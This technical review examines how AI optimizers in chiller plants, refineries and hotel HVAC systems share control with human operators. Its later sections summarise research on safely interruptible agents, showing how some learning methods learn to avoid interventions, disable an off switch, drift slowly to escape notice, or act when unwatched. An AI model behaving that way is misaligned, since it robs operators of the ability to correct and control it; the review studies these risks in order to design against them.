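To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each facility. Both controllers therefore ran in similar weather, whereas comparing one month with the next would have mixed the controller's effect with changes in the weather. They also ran on a similar spread of weekdays. Because a week has seven days, each controller ran every other Monday.

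Each handover still affected the next day's results. If the outgoing controller had left the water unusually cold, for example, its successor would use less energy for the first hour or so, even if it was no more efficient. The researchers therefore dropped the two hours of data after every handover, about 8 percent of the total. They then compared the controllers only within hours of similar outdoor temperature and building load, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time the plant spent in each condition.

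The optimizer used about 9 percent less energy than the sequence of operations at one facility and 13 percent less at the other. It generally met the observation constraints about as often as the sequence of operations did. Trane had tuned the sequence of operations before the trials, so Luo and colleagues expect higher savings at an average plant. But the trials took place in the months between hot and cool seasons, and the optimizer saved less when the weather was hot and the load was high, so savings might be smaller over a full year with a long summer.

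The design works well for comparing two controllers in settled operation, but it leaves out the savings lost when switching between them. If operators took a plant out of AI control for one hour every day, and the savings took two more hours to resume after the return, a 9 percent saving would apply to only 21 hours of the day and average about 7.9 percent. Luo and colleagues don't report how often the optimizer lost control or for how long, so the real figure can't be calculated.

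### Successors in industry

Little detail about Google's system seems to have become public since 2018. Jim Gao, who helped develop it and co-wrote the 2018 account, has taken the approach to other companies as co-founder and chief executive of Phaidra, a Seattle company that sells learned control for cooling plants. According to Phaidra's *breakthrough AI driven liquid cooling management*, he previously led DeepMind's energy team.

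The drug maker Merck, one of Phaidra's first customers, moved from recommendations to direct control, as Google had. Phaidra's *Autonomous AI Control of Mission Critical Cooling at Merck* (2024) describes a demonstration in spring 2021 in which staff at a Pennsylvania manufacturing site reviewed the optimizer's recommendations, entered those they accepted, and explained why they rejected the others. Energy use at that chiller plant was 16.2 percent lower than under the local rules. Merck then approved direct control of all four chiller plants on the site.

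By the end of 2022, the AI had been running each plant an average of 84 percent of the time, which left nearly four hours a day when it was off. Phaidra doesn't break down that time by cause, but operators could trigger a bumpless transfer to local control whenever they needed to change equipment. The AI kept receiving live data while it was off, so it had current readings when it resumed. The four plants share a chilled water loop. Their combined results were weaker than those of the one-plant demonstration, and Phaidra and Merck attributed this to a lack of coordination. In early 2023 Phaidra added a fifth agent to divide the load among the plants.

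Phaidra's rules for when its AI gives up control are broader than those in the Trane trials. Phaidra's *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024) lists an operator's kill switch and automatic returns to local control after sensor drift, a lost connection, a cyberattack or a badly configured constraint. Constraints can also end up badly configured when operators change the control strategy by hand and nobody updates the AI. In Phaidra's *AI Controls Support AI Demand Surge* (2024), an openly fictional operator's diary, the AI turns itself off if someone makes a manual change outside its constraints, and stays off until staff want it back.

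Taken literally, that rule protects an operator's large changes better than small ones. Suppose the AI may set chilled water anywhere from 42 to 48 °F. An operator who enters 40 °F puts the whole plant under local control, so the AI can't overwrite the value. An operator who enters 43 °F stays within the constraints and leaves the AI in control, so it could replace the value on its next cycle unless the BMS has a separate hold.

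Phaidra has since moved into AI data centres where liquid cools the processors. Phaidra (2026) reports live tests, with the chip maker NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave, of an agent that sends setpoints to coolant distribution units, which circulate the liquid. Conventional PID control responds only after the coolant warms up, which takes three to five minutes. The agent uses the computers' power draw to predict the heat, which cuts the effective delay to less than 10 seconds. Phaidra found that temperature overshoots were 75 to 80 percent smaller than with well-tuned PID control. An operator could hardly review individual setpoints at that speed, so limits and holds would have to be in place beforehand.

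Phaidra also sells Prism, an AI platform for running data centres that advises staff and helps them troubleshoot problems. Phaidra's *News & announcements* records Prism's launch in March 2026 and a partnership with Aligned Data Centers that September, in which Prism is meant to give operators insights.

Independent evidence on these newer systems is still limited. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study in which a controller trained on existing records saved 14 to 21 percent of energy at one production data centre. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators could save at their own sites.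 Google's 40 percent figure is still the industry's best-known benchmark ten years after its announcement, although it came from a system in which people entered the setpoints by hand.

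## Refineries and chemical plants run by learned optimizers

When operators take a Google cooling plant out of AI control, programmed rules take over. If the AI in a chemical plant replaced a person, as it did at a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, switching it off means someone has to move the valves by hand again. The Yokkaichi controller is one of three learned systems that can be compared in some detail, although nearly all the public information about them comes from the companies that built or bought them.

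### The three plants

The Yokkaichi column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. Rain and cold disturb the column. Neither the DCS nor advanced process control (APC, the family of supervisory programs that includes MPC) could handle two of its valves, so operators adjusted them by hand. Yokogawa, which made the DCS, and JSR, which owned the plant, reported that a reinforcement learning program had controlled the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022 (Yokogawa 2022). JSR sold the business that April, and it became ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the new owner would formally adopt the program after almost a year of testing, during which the column used 40 percent less steam than under manual control. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated interview with the plant's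 staff, describes the program as still in use. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article that Yokogawa sponsored, presents the project as an example for others to follow.

ENEOS, the oil company that bought JSR's rubber business, developed a separate system for its Kawasaki refinery with the AI company Preferred Networks. ENEOS (2021) reported a two-day trial on a butadiene unit there, in which the AI monitored 25 key measurements and moved 12 valves. Continuous operation began in January 2023 with 13 measurements and 9 valves, according to ENEOS (2023), which does not explain the reduction. ENEOS (2024) announced that AI had also been running the refinery's crude distillation unit since January 2024, reading 930 sensors and adjusting 13 valves. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an undated web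 page, lists both systems as in regular operation. The company planned to extend them to its other refineries. ENEOS (2026), a company interview, mentions a plan covering nine refineries, but that plan is for AI maintenance systems.

Big West Oil has a refinery in Utah that processes about 36,000 barrels a day. In PTQ (2025), a refining trade journal, Travis Legrande of Big West and Mitchell McCloud of Imubit describe learned controllers on two of its distillation towers. One is the debutanizer, which separates light gases from gasoline, and the other strips light material out of diesel. They report 2 percent more throughput on the debutanizer and a diesel tower that runs 4 to 5 °F closer to its quality limit. They give no start dates, but they describe the controllers as in use and plan to add more units. *Closed-loop control on a refinery debutanizer, FCC riser and diesel stripper*, an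 Imubit marketing article by Buenemann, describes an unnamed US refinery with the same two controllers and another on the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into gasoline. This is very probably the Big West refinery, because the article's account of the debutanizer closely matches one in which Imubit names Big West.

The public accounts leave several basic questions about control unanswered:

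| Question | Yokkaichi | Kawasaki | Big West |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the AI write? | Positions of two valves | "Adjusts" 9 valves on one unit, 13 on the other | Targets for two variables on each tower |
| Who switches it on? | Not stated | Not stated | Operators |
| What can operators remove? | The whole AI | Not stated | One unit's controller |
| What limits its writes? | The equipment's permitted range | A range of safe operation | Limits set by plant engineers |
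| What follows a lost connection? | A planned response, with no details | Not stated | Not stated |
| How does control return to it? | Not stated | Not stated | An operator switches it on; starting values not stated |

### Valve positions and setpoints

At Yokkaichi the program sets the valves directly, as an operator would in manual mode, with no PID formula in between. If it stops, the valves presumably stay where they are, and nothing corrects the column until a person does. For example, if the level gauge's full range holds 10 cubic metres and inflow exceeds outflow by one cubic metre an hour when the program stops, the level rises by 10 points an hour. The plant's staff say the program keeps the level within 5 percent of its target. If that means five points on the gauge, the level would go from its target to the edge of the band in half an hour. The staff hope to narrow the band to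 about 2 percent, which would shorten that time to 12 minutes.

Big West's controllers write targets to the existing APC or DCS. On the debutanizer, these targets are the heat supplied at the bottom of the tower and the temperature of the liquid returning to the top. If the optimizer stops, the loops below it can keep holding the last targets, as the refinery heater's loops did when its optimizer crashed. ENEOS's wording leaves it unclear whether the system at Kawasaki moves valves directly or changes the setpoints of the loops that move them, because "adjust" could mean either.

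An optimizer that writes setpoints can still overwrite an operator's entry. Buenemann gives the interval between writes as "minute by minute", so an entry made at a random moment would last about 30 seconds on average if nothing protected it. Big West's operators can also disagree with the controller by changing its constraints and targets, which Imubit trained them to do. For example, diesel might need a flash point (the temperature at which its vapour can ignite) of at least 130 °F, with the controller aiming for 133. On a night when the tower keeps flooding, an operator might want a wider margin. If the operator raises the tower's temperature by hand, the change might last a minute, but a flash target raised to 138 stays until somebody changes it, and the optimizer works towards it.

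This works for a disagreement about the product, but it is less help to an operator who is worried about a vibrating pump and needs to limit its flow or put its loop on hold. In Buenemann's article, plant engineers are responsible for the limits around the controller, so on a night shift it matters a good deal which of those limits an operator may change.

### Who may switch it off

Yokkaichi's staff say they can simply stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation if something goes wrong. In normal operation, though, operators moved these two valves by hand and had to intervene often when the weather changed. An operator who stops the AI in a rainstorm takes on that work when the valves need frequent adjustment, after months with little practice.

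One member of the plant's staff also recalled that operators phoned several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The interview doesn't include the answer they got or whether anyone stopped the AI. Yokogawa summarized the run as needing only monitoring and "basically, no human intervention".

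The operators evidently could stop the program but were unsure whether they were allowed to. They may have called a colleague first out of ordinary courtesy, since the run was a prominent trial. But a phone call takes time, and if nobody answers, an operator who doubts a valve movement has to decide alone. A written rule that any operator may stop the AI at any time and explain afterwards would have made the calls unnecessary.

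These calls are the closest thing to a conflict in the published accounts of the three plants. None of the accounts describes a contention incident, such as an optimizer reversing an operator's setpoint or driving up the target of a loop in manual. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because press releases and customer stories rarely include such incidents, and a plant may not count a setpoint that changes back after a minute as one.

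Imubit tells customers that its AI works within boundaries that operators define and "can always be overridden". The narrower claim that operators can turn the AI off has better support at Big West, where a refinery employee put his name to an article identifying operations staff as the people who can do so. Buenemann likewise describes operators switching a controller on or off depending on whether they trust it. Neither account covers an operator who wants to change one value and leave the controller running.

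Switching off one controller can also cause trouble for another. At the refinery in Buenemann's article, the cracker's controller pushes production towards the limits of the downstream equipment, including the debutanizer. Suppose the debutanizer can take 100 units of feed when operators run it and 102 when its own controller does, in line with the 2 percent gain at Big West. An operator who distrusts the debutanizer's controller switches it off. If the cracker's controller still treats 102 as the limit, it sends two more units than the debutanizer can now separate, and the tower floods. The operator may well conclude that the debutanizer was the problem. To prevent this, the cracker's controller needs to check whether the debutanizer's controller is on and lower its limit when it is switched off.

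### Limits and lost connections

*信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* (2021) describes the limits on the AI at the Japanese plants and predates continuous operation of either system. It is a set of worked examples on the reliability of industrial AI from 石油コンビナート等災害防止3省連絡会議, a council of three government bodies. Both designs restrict the AI's output to a range that corresponds to safe operation of the equipment. Interlocks, which stop or block equipment when set conditions are not met, work independently of the AI.

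The ENEOS design also requires the system to show whether the plant's present conditions lie inside or outside the range of its training data, and to keep the rate at which it mistakes unfamiliar conditions for familiar ones below a set level. A warning that conditions are outside the range could give operators a reason to take over without having to judge a particular valve movement. The design document doesn't cover what happens after a warning, such as whether the AI keeps writing to the control system. ENEOS's later announcements don't mention the warning, so it is unclear whether the systems now running include it.

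None of the three public accounts explains what the valves do if the AI loses contact with the plant. Yokogawa's 2022 overview mentions planned responses to an AI malfunction without giving details. At Big West, an internet failure shouldn't stop the controller, because it runs on a computer at the refinery, isolated from the cloud system where Imubit trains it. The link between that computer and the DCS can still fail. Fieldbus mode shedding would suit Big West's targets, since a loop can fall back to a local setpoint. At Yokkaichi, the two valves had no working automatic control to fall back to, so the most useful response is probably an alarm loud enough to bring an operator to the screen within minutes.

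### From simulation to closed loop

The Yokkaichi project took about 17 months to get from its start in August 2020 to the 35-day run:

1. Yokogawa modelled the plant in a simulator, using design information, and the program learned there by trial and error.
2. The companies checked the program against past operating data, including how it behaved when problems had occurred.
3. They ran it on live data. Operators typed its proposed valve positions into the DCS, and the checks included whether veteran operators were satisfied with them.
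4. They relied on the existing interlocks for safety and connected the program to the DCS.

Imubit says its controllers also learn in a simulator, though one fitted to the plant's historical data, and then usually run in advisory mode, where operators can accept, modify or reject each recommendation. In the company's standard roadmap, plant management authorizes the final switch to closed loop. ENEOS's published accounts describe no advisory stage. In the government examples, the output of ENEOS's system goes straight to the plant, whereas JSR's operators judged each proposal from experience.

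Rejected recommendations indicate where operators would conflict with the optimizer in closed loop. Suppose an optimizer makes a recommendation every five minutes for two weeks, 4,032 in all, and operators reject 200. Rejections come in runs, because an operator who disagrees at 02:00 usually still disagrees at 02:05. If a typical disagreement lasts an hour, the 200 rejections amount to about 17 disagreements, or slightly more than one a day despite a 95 percent acceptance rate. In closed loop, the operator would spend each of those hours wanting a different value from the one the optimizer set, and the plant would need a hold to cover it.

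The reasons for rejections matter more than the count. If 12 of the 17 rejections came during rain, the model probably handles rain badly, or the operators are more cautious in rain than they need to be. Engineers can find out which before they close the loop. If the other five came from one operator, training that operator may be enough. Modified recommendations are even more useful, because they show how far and in which direction the operator would have moved the setpoint. A log of only acceptances and rejections omits this information. An acceptance is weak evidence of agreement when a busy operator is clicking through the list.

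The length of the advisory stage limits what it can catch. Imubit's roadmap allows one to two weeks for it, while another of its articles has operators gaining confidence over weeks and months. If some condition arises at random once every $\tau$ days on average, the chance that an advisory stage of $t$ days never meets it is

$$P = e^{-t/\tau}$$

A two-week advisory trial has a 63 percent chance of missing an event that happens about once a month, and a twelve-week trial has a 6 percent chance. A trial held only in winter can't cover summer conditions at all. The 35 days at Yokkaichi were all in January and February, and the plant needed a further year of running to cover an outdoor temperature range of about 40 °C.

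Even a long advisory stage doesn't show operators how the closed loop will behave. A program that continuously moves two valves together behaves differently when a person enters its numbers one after the other. The Yokkaichi staff say a human can't operate the two valves at once, but the AI can. This may be why operators were still phoning during the 35-day run, after a stage designed to check that experienced colleagues were satisfied. A short closed-loop trial with an engineer in the control room, before any long unattended run, would reveal such unease sooner.

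Big West chose to start with a controller that people could understand. The debutanizer model was relatively simple, senior operators checked its predictions, and the tower improved within a day or two. Imubit quotes Legrande as calling early support from operators essential. Operators used to change one thing on the tower, wait hours for the result and then change another. After working with the controller, they began to make several small adjustments together, and the habit spread to control desks without AI. Big West now trains operators on an offline copy of the model, where they practise handling upsets and compete for the best economic result.

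Training like this should reduce disagreement, partly by making the operators' choices resemble the optimizer's. That is good when the optimizer is right, but an operator who learned the tower from the same model is less likely to notice when the model is wrong. It therefore seems wise to keep some training with experienced colleagues, Big West's previous method.

### Optimizers that operators switched off

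Operators who stop trusting an optimizer tend to turn it off. Imubit describes how this happens with conventional advanced process control (APC). Equipment fouls and feedstock changes, but the engineers who could update the controller's model have retired or are busy. Operators notice that the controller's moves no longer suit the plant, so they start overriding them and choosing more cautious setpoints. Eventually somebody switches the controller to manual. Imubit also cites an estimate, without naming its source, that poor APC maintenance costs the world's chemical industries about $56 billion a year.

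Imubit's story is plausible, but the company sells the replacement and gives no figure for how many controllers operators have switched off. Yokogawa, which also sells an alternative, says that even at plants with PID and APC, experienced operators have to halt automatic control when the weather changes suddenly. Those operators may trust the controller on an ordinary day. They step in because of a known weakness and can hand control back when the weather settles, whereas a controller they no longer trust may stay off for years.

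Learned optimizers can lose trust in the same way. At the refinery in Buenemann's article, the cracker controller's gains slowed after changes elsewhere altered the quality of its feed, and the team had to retrain the model on new data. That fits poorly with Imubit's claim that its AI adapts without waiting for engineers to retune it, though the company acknowledges periodic updates. Yokogawa reported in 2023 that the same model could stay in use at Yokkaichi after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but according to the later interview page, a new, more stable version started after the shutdown in April 2022. Perhaps the old model could have stayed in use but the engineers preferred a better one. The plant's staff are now building another, and say they can go straight back to the current model if the new one fails.

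A plant can watch for lost trust by recording when each controller is on and who switched it. Average hours can hide contention between crews. If the day crew runs the debutanizer controller for its whole 12-hour shift and the night crew never does, the controller is on 50 percent of the time, and the tower goes through an unplanned handover every morning and evening. Big West's article reports high engagement with its controllers but gives no hours, and ENEOS publishes no hours for Kawasaki. High figures wouldn't necessarily show trust, since operators may leave a controller on because they aren't sure they're allowed to turn it off.

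## An optimizer that keeps learning while operators override it

Engineers updated the models at Yokkaichi and at the refinery in Buenemann's article occasionally, and they decided when to do it. An optimizer can also train every night on its own site's records, including those from hours when operators overrode it. How the software stores and uses those records affects how it treats operators' commands the next day.

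*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for hotels. Every five minutes, a program on a small computer in the building reads the sensors and calculates how far to open the chilled-water valve on each air-conditioning unit, from 0 to 100 percent. Like the Yokkaichi program, it sets valve positions directly.

The program has two versions. The first learned in a simulator built from the building's past data and no longer changes. Since 19 September 2026 it has run in shadow operation on 104 units at one hotel, so the computer logs its recommendations but sends none to a valve. The second version trains at 02:00 each night on the day's records and older ones. Another program scores the result on data from Sundays held out of training, and an approved version replaces the old one between two decisions. The second version has also run only in shadow,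 so the project shows how such safeguards can work but not how they fare with operators.

### The gate on writes

Only one program on the hotel's computer communicates with the BMS, and it writes commands only for units that a register lists as "live". Each unit is in either a shadow or an active state. The software activates a unit after at least five hours if the predicted rate of violations is below 40 percent, though an operator can activate it sooner. It returns the unit to shadow if the measured rate reaches 60 percent. None of these rules has a learned parameter, so the nightly training can't loosen them. In the shadow trial, Ali and colleagues found no writes to the BMS from the learned program.

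The register is a write permission for a whole unit, so once a unit is live and active, the register does not protect values an operator enters. The automatic move to active could also undo an operator's decision. If an operator could return a unit to shadow by hand and did so at 22:00, the five-hour rule might make it active again at 03:00, unless the software distinguished manual changes from automatic ones.

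### Ten points from the last command

A limit on valve movement applies to every command. If $a_t$ is the position that the program calculates and $\bar a_{t-1}$ is the last command that the valve received, the new command is

$$\bar a_t = \text{clip}\big(\bar a_{t-1} + \text{clip}(a_t - \bar a_{t-1},\ -10,\ 10),\ 0,\ 100\big)$$

where clip cuts a number off at the two limits after it. The valve can therefore move at most 10 percentage points at a time, starting from the last executed command, whoever issued it.

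Suppose 300 guests arrive early for a banquet, and at 11:02 an operator opens the ballroom's valve to 80 percent. The unit is live, and the optimizer calculates 30 percent every cycle.

| Time | Source of the command | Valve command |
|---|---|---|
| 11:02 | Operator | 80% |
| 11:05 | Optimizer | 70% |
| 11:10 | Optimizer | 60% |
| 11:15 | Optimizer | 50% |
| 11:20 | Optimizer | 40% |
| 11:25 | Optimizer | 30% |

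The optimizer erases the override in five moves, just as small steps erased the operator's 342 °C on the refinery heater. The hotel system also has a guard that holds the valve for three cycles and ignores differences under 2 points. If the guard holds each new command for three cycles, the valve still reaches 30 percent at about 12:05, well before the banquet ends.

Starting from the last executed command prevents a jump at handback, but the limit applies to the operator's command of 80 just as it does to the optimizer's own commands. Only an operator hold would protect the operator's setting. Ali and colleagues describe no hold for a single valve, and a hotel would need one before making any unit live.

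### Units that showed ACTIVE without a command

In tests of the hotel system, 78 of the 104 units reported ACTIVE, which indicates that the optimizer is in charge, even though the program's interface returned an empty command. Ali and colleagues report that the tests caught the fault before it reached production.

On a live site, an operator could easily act on such a label. If the ballroom is at 26 °C and its unit shows ACTIVE, the operator may assume that the optimizer is already responding and wait half an hour, when no command is coming. The opposite error would be worse. If a unit shows shadow while the optimizer's writes are reaching the valve, a technician may start work on a valve that can move.

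A wrong label can also corrupt the training data. If the software used the label to decide whose commands the records contain, it would attribute the BMS's decisions on 78 units to the optimizer. The display should therefore depend on the latest commands instead of a stored state:

| What happened in the last cycle | What the display should show |
|---|---|
| The optimizer sent a command, and the BMS reads back the same value | Optimizer in control |
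| The optimizer sent a command, and the BMS reads back another value | Optimizer's command not in force, with the source of the current value |
| The optimizer sent no command | Optimizer not in control |

### Recording the command that was in force

Each row of the hotel's training data contains the situation, the command, the resulting reward (a score for comfort and energy use) and the next situation. The recorder stores each row after the next sensor reading, using the command that was executed even if the optimizer recommended a different one.

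The hospital chiller shows why this matters. It draws 400 kW at 7.5 °C and 12 kW more for each degree colder. Suppose it runs at the optimizer's setpoint of 7.0 °C on ordinary days, while on humid days the optimizer calculates 7.5 °C but an operator holds the setpoint at 6.0 °C. For simplicity, the cooling load is the same every day.

| Day | Optimizer's value (°C) | Value in force (°C) | Power (kW) |
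|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.0 | 7.0 | 406 |
| Humid | 7.5 | 6.0 | 418 |

If the log stores the optimizer's values, the effect of warmer water on power appears to be

$$\frac{418 - 406}{7.5 - 7.0} = +24\ \text{kW per degree}$$

With the values in force, it is

$$\frac{418 - 406}{6.0 - 7.0} = -12\ \text{kW per degree}$$

The second figure is correct. An optimizer trained on the first would make the water colder to save electricity, and its bill would rise.

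*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a trial of learned control on a home heat pump, recommends removing rows where the chosen and implemented actions differ. This also prevents the false slope, but on the chiller it would remove every humid day, so the optimizer would learn nothing about the conditions in which operators override it. Removal makes more sense when nobody knows which value was in force.

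An override partway through a cycle leaves two valve positions to record in one row. Between 11:00 and 11:05, the ballroom valve was at 30 percent for two minutes and at 80 percent for three. Storing either number would be wrong. The time-weighted average of 60 percent is closer, but it may be simpler to mark the row and leave it out, since it covers only five minutes.

Even an accurate record of commands can mislead the optimizer about cause and effect. The first version of the hotel's optimizer trained in a simulator that looked up similar moments in the building's past. On some units, the simulator reproduced the pattern that valves are open when rooms are hot but missed the cooling that an open valve provides. At the second hotel, energy use rose with valve opening in the raw data, but the simulator reversed this relationship on 26 of 45 units. Partly because of these failures, Ali and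 colleagues replaced the simulator with recorded sequences, which they call "the one teacher always correct about causality".

That claim is too strong where operators intervene. The ballroom's log shows the valve going to 80 percent and the temperature then rising, because 300 people came in. Without a column for the number of guests, a learner could conclude that opening the valve warms the room. Operators often act on information that no sensor provides, so learning from their overrides is especially prone to this error. Recording the reason for each override in a form the software can use as an input would reduce the error.

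### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

Recording the right command does not settle how an override should affect the optimizer's later choices. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how people can repeatedly interrupt a learning program without teaching it to prevent or seek interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time. When the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. If the robot's learning program treats the shutdowns as part of the task, it learns to stay indoors, although its designers care more about the boxes outside.

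A program is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, its own rule for choosing actions approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. During an interruption, another rule temporarily takes over. The probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\theta_t\, I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t\, I(s)\big)\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

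Here $\pi$ is the program's own rule, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the rule in force during the interruption, $I(s)$ indicates whether someone calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the call takes effect.

The result depends on how the program learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, they move the estimate toward a target, made up of the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the next situation $s'$:

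$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Q-learning uses the best action available next, whatever actually happens, while Sarsa uses the action that the system really takes next, including an operator's.

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9. The next situation is worth 10 if operators leave the optimizer alone and 4 if they override it, which they do half the time. Q-learning's target is

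$$1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$$

Sarsa's target is 10 half the time and $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$ otherwise, so on average it is

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4.6 = 7.3$$

If another action is worth 8, Q-learning still chooses the first action, but Sarsa switches to the other and so learns to avoid the place where operators step in. With these numbers, Sarsa switches once operators override more than 37 percent of the time.

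Avoiding that situation might be harmless, or even what the operators want. But an optimizer that loses value with each override can also gain by making overrides less likely. If operators react to a ten-point change and ignore a one-point drift, a program that learns as Sarsa does could learn to favour drifting. Q-learning has no such incentive, but its estimate doesn't change when operators step in. It will calculate 30 percent for the ballroom again as soon as the operator hands the valve back, so a safely interruptible optimizer still needs a hold.

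Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes so with a small change, which is to use an action drawn from the program's own rule in the target in place of the one really taken. The proof for Q-learning has several conditions:

- The number of situations is finite, and the program can get from any one to any other.
- It keeps trying every action in every situation, while choosing the best-known action more and more often.
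- Rewards are bounded, and the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate.
- A call for interruption takes effect with a probability that approaches 1 over time but is not 1 from the start.
- The designers have specified the reward correctly.

The fourth condition is awkward for a plant because it makes some overrides fail by design, which no operator should accept. One schedule that satisfies the proof is $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\log t$. After a year of five-minute cycles, $t$ is about 105,000 and $\theta_t$ is about 0.91, so roughly one override in twelve would fail. A different constant in the schedule makes failures rarer. But if overrides always work and operators always step in at the same point, the optimizer gets no data on what its own action would have done there.

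The hotel program also learns from records with a neural network, whereas the proof assumes a table of values and unlimited trial and error. Orseau and Armstrong's result therefore explains why some optimizers learn to avoid operators, but it doesn't guarantee how a particular product will behave. They also leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions. An optimizer should cool the building before a chiller's planned two-hour shutdown, but one that learns as if nobody will interrupt it has no incentive to do so.

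### Which differences the optimizer should ignore

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any case where the executed action differs from the chosen one. They confirmed that Q-learning ignores overrides if its records contain the executed action, but learns to take overrides into account if its records contain the chosen action.

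With the same numbers, suppose the log always attributes the outcome in the next situation to the optimizer's own action, even when the operator's was in force. Half the outcomes are worth 10 and half are worth 4, so the action's estimated value falls to 7. Unless some other action there is worth more, Q-learning's target becomes $1 + 0.9 \times 7 = 7.3$, the same as Sarsa's. The logging error that gave the chiller a false response to temperature therefore also gives the optimizer an incentive to avoid operators.

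Langlois and Everitt tested several methods on a small grid where a supervisor might stop the program before it reached its goal, unless the program first pressed a button that disabled the off switch. The test comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which holds that a program should neither seek nor avoid interruptions. Ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the switch, as did an evolution strategy, which tries many variants of a program and favours those with the highest total reward. Q-learning and a modified Sarsa did not.

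That last result matters for plants that choose between candidate optimizers by performance. If the scores include hours when operators intervened, the choice can favour candidates that, for bad reasons, provoke fewer interventions, even if each candidate's own training ignores overrides. The hotel's evaluator mostly avoids this risk because it scores candidates on recorded days without letting them act.

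Ignoring changed actions also has a drawback. In another test, the program could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves then became random. Q-learning drank the whisky because it ignored this interference just as it ignored a supervisor. A plant optimizer could make the same mistake by moving a valve so often that it begins to stick.

Langlois and Everitt point out that a program can do well in both tests if its designers decide which changes count as overrides and which belong to the environment. In a plant, that comes down to what the log stores:

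| Why the two commands differ | Command to store | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An operator overrode the optimizer | The one in force | The optimizer should learn the plant's response, not the operator's habits |
| The BMS applied a fixed limit | Either one | The same command always produces the same change |
| The valve stuck | The one sent | The optimizer should learn that its commands have lost some effect |

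The Trane trials treated the BMS's alterations as part of the plant's response, so they fit the second row. For the table to be applied, the log must record both commands and the source of the difference between them.

The hotel program mixes the two kinds of learning. Its general method, soft actor-critic, calculates targets using actions from the program's own rule, so this part ignores overrides as the modified Sarsa does. But in a replay of past data, its estimates adjusted too slowly, and after 55,000 updates it estimated a value of −2 where the records showed about −30. Ali and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls each estimate toward the total reward recorded afterwards, using only rows followed by at least 16 hours of data.

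If an operator opened a valve to 80 percent during those hours, that total includes the effects. The reward also deducts points for valve movement and for how far the valve is open, so the override itself can lower the score. The added term therefore gives the program some of Sarsa's sensitivity to operators. The effect may be tiny if overrides are rare, but it is worth measuring before a unit goes live.

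### What an override is evidence of

The case for ignoring overrides depends on Orseau and Armstrong's assumption that the reward is correct, and in a plant it often isn't. The hotel's reward covers temperature error, energy, valve movement and valve opening. An operator who opens a valve to dry out a damp room is doing something useful that the reward doesn't measure. A program that ignores the override will calculate the same poor valve position the next day. On this view, an override is evidence that the optimizer was wrong, and training should use it.

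Robotics researchers have widely adopted this view. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the HIL-SERL system stores people's corrections with both its demonstrations and its ordinary experience, and Sirius treats each takeover as a corrective label and as evidence of how far the person trusts the robot. *BEE* (2026) requires the robot to stay close to people's corrections where they are consistent and gives it more freedom to pursue reward where they vary. In a refinery, this approach would keep the optimizer close to 342 °C if every shift chose that value for a hot tube, and give it more freedom if one shift chose 342 °C and another 352 °C.

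Research on automatic safety checks also supports learning from interventions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared methods that block or replace unsafe actions on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor drone, and found that deducting reward each time the check intervened improved training. That suits a check with a fixed rule, because the program can avoid the penalty only by choosing actions that the rule verifies as safe. An operator applies no fixed rule and may not be looking, so the same penalty could encourage a program to act when nobody is watching. Even an automatic check can be vulnerable, and Langlois and Everitt cite earlier work in which a program learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter.

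People's corrections are also less reliable than many of these systems assume. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, even though the robot's latest action was about as good as at other times. Their corrections were worse than both the actions of a well-trained reference program and people's own demonstrations. The fully trained robot often preferred a different solution, such as gripping an object from the other side.

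For a plant, this suggests that an override at 10:02 may be a response to the previous half hour, so blaming the command written at 10:00 would often be a mistake. It also suggests that copying the operator's value is risky. The study was small, with eight people supervising a simulated arm, and experienced operators may make better corrections on equipment they know. But they have less time, since each looks after hundreds of loops, and they often need only a safe value, not the best one.

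*Q-OIL* gives the program a bonus for actions that people chose, which encourages it to try them, but the bonus must not make interruptions attractive. Suppose that in some situation the optimizer's own action is worth 10, the operator's is worth 9, and the bonus is 3. The program rates the operator's action at 12 and tries it. If the 12 also counts toward the value of the previous step, that step's target rises from 10 to $1 + 0.9 \times 12 = 11.8$, and the program learns to seek situations where operators step in. Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this by keeping two sets of estimates. The bonus affects only the choice of action, while the value passed back to the previous step uses the operator's 9 without the bonus, which gives a target of 9.1. In their experiments, success rates were 10 to 50 percent higher than with competing methods.

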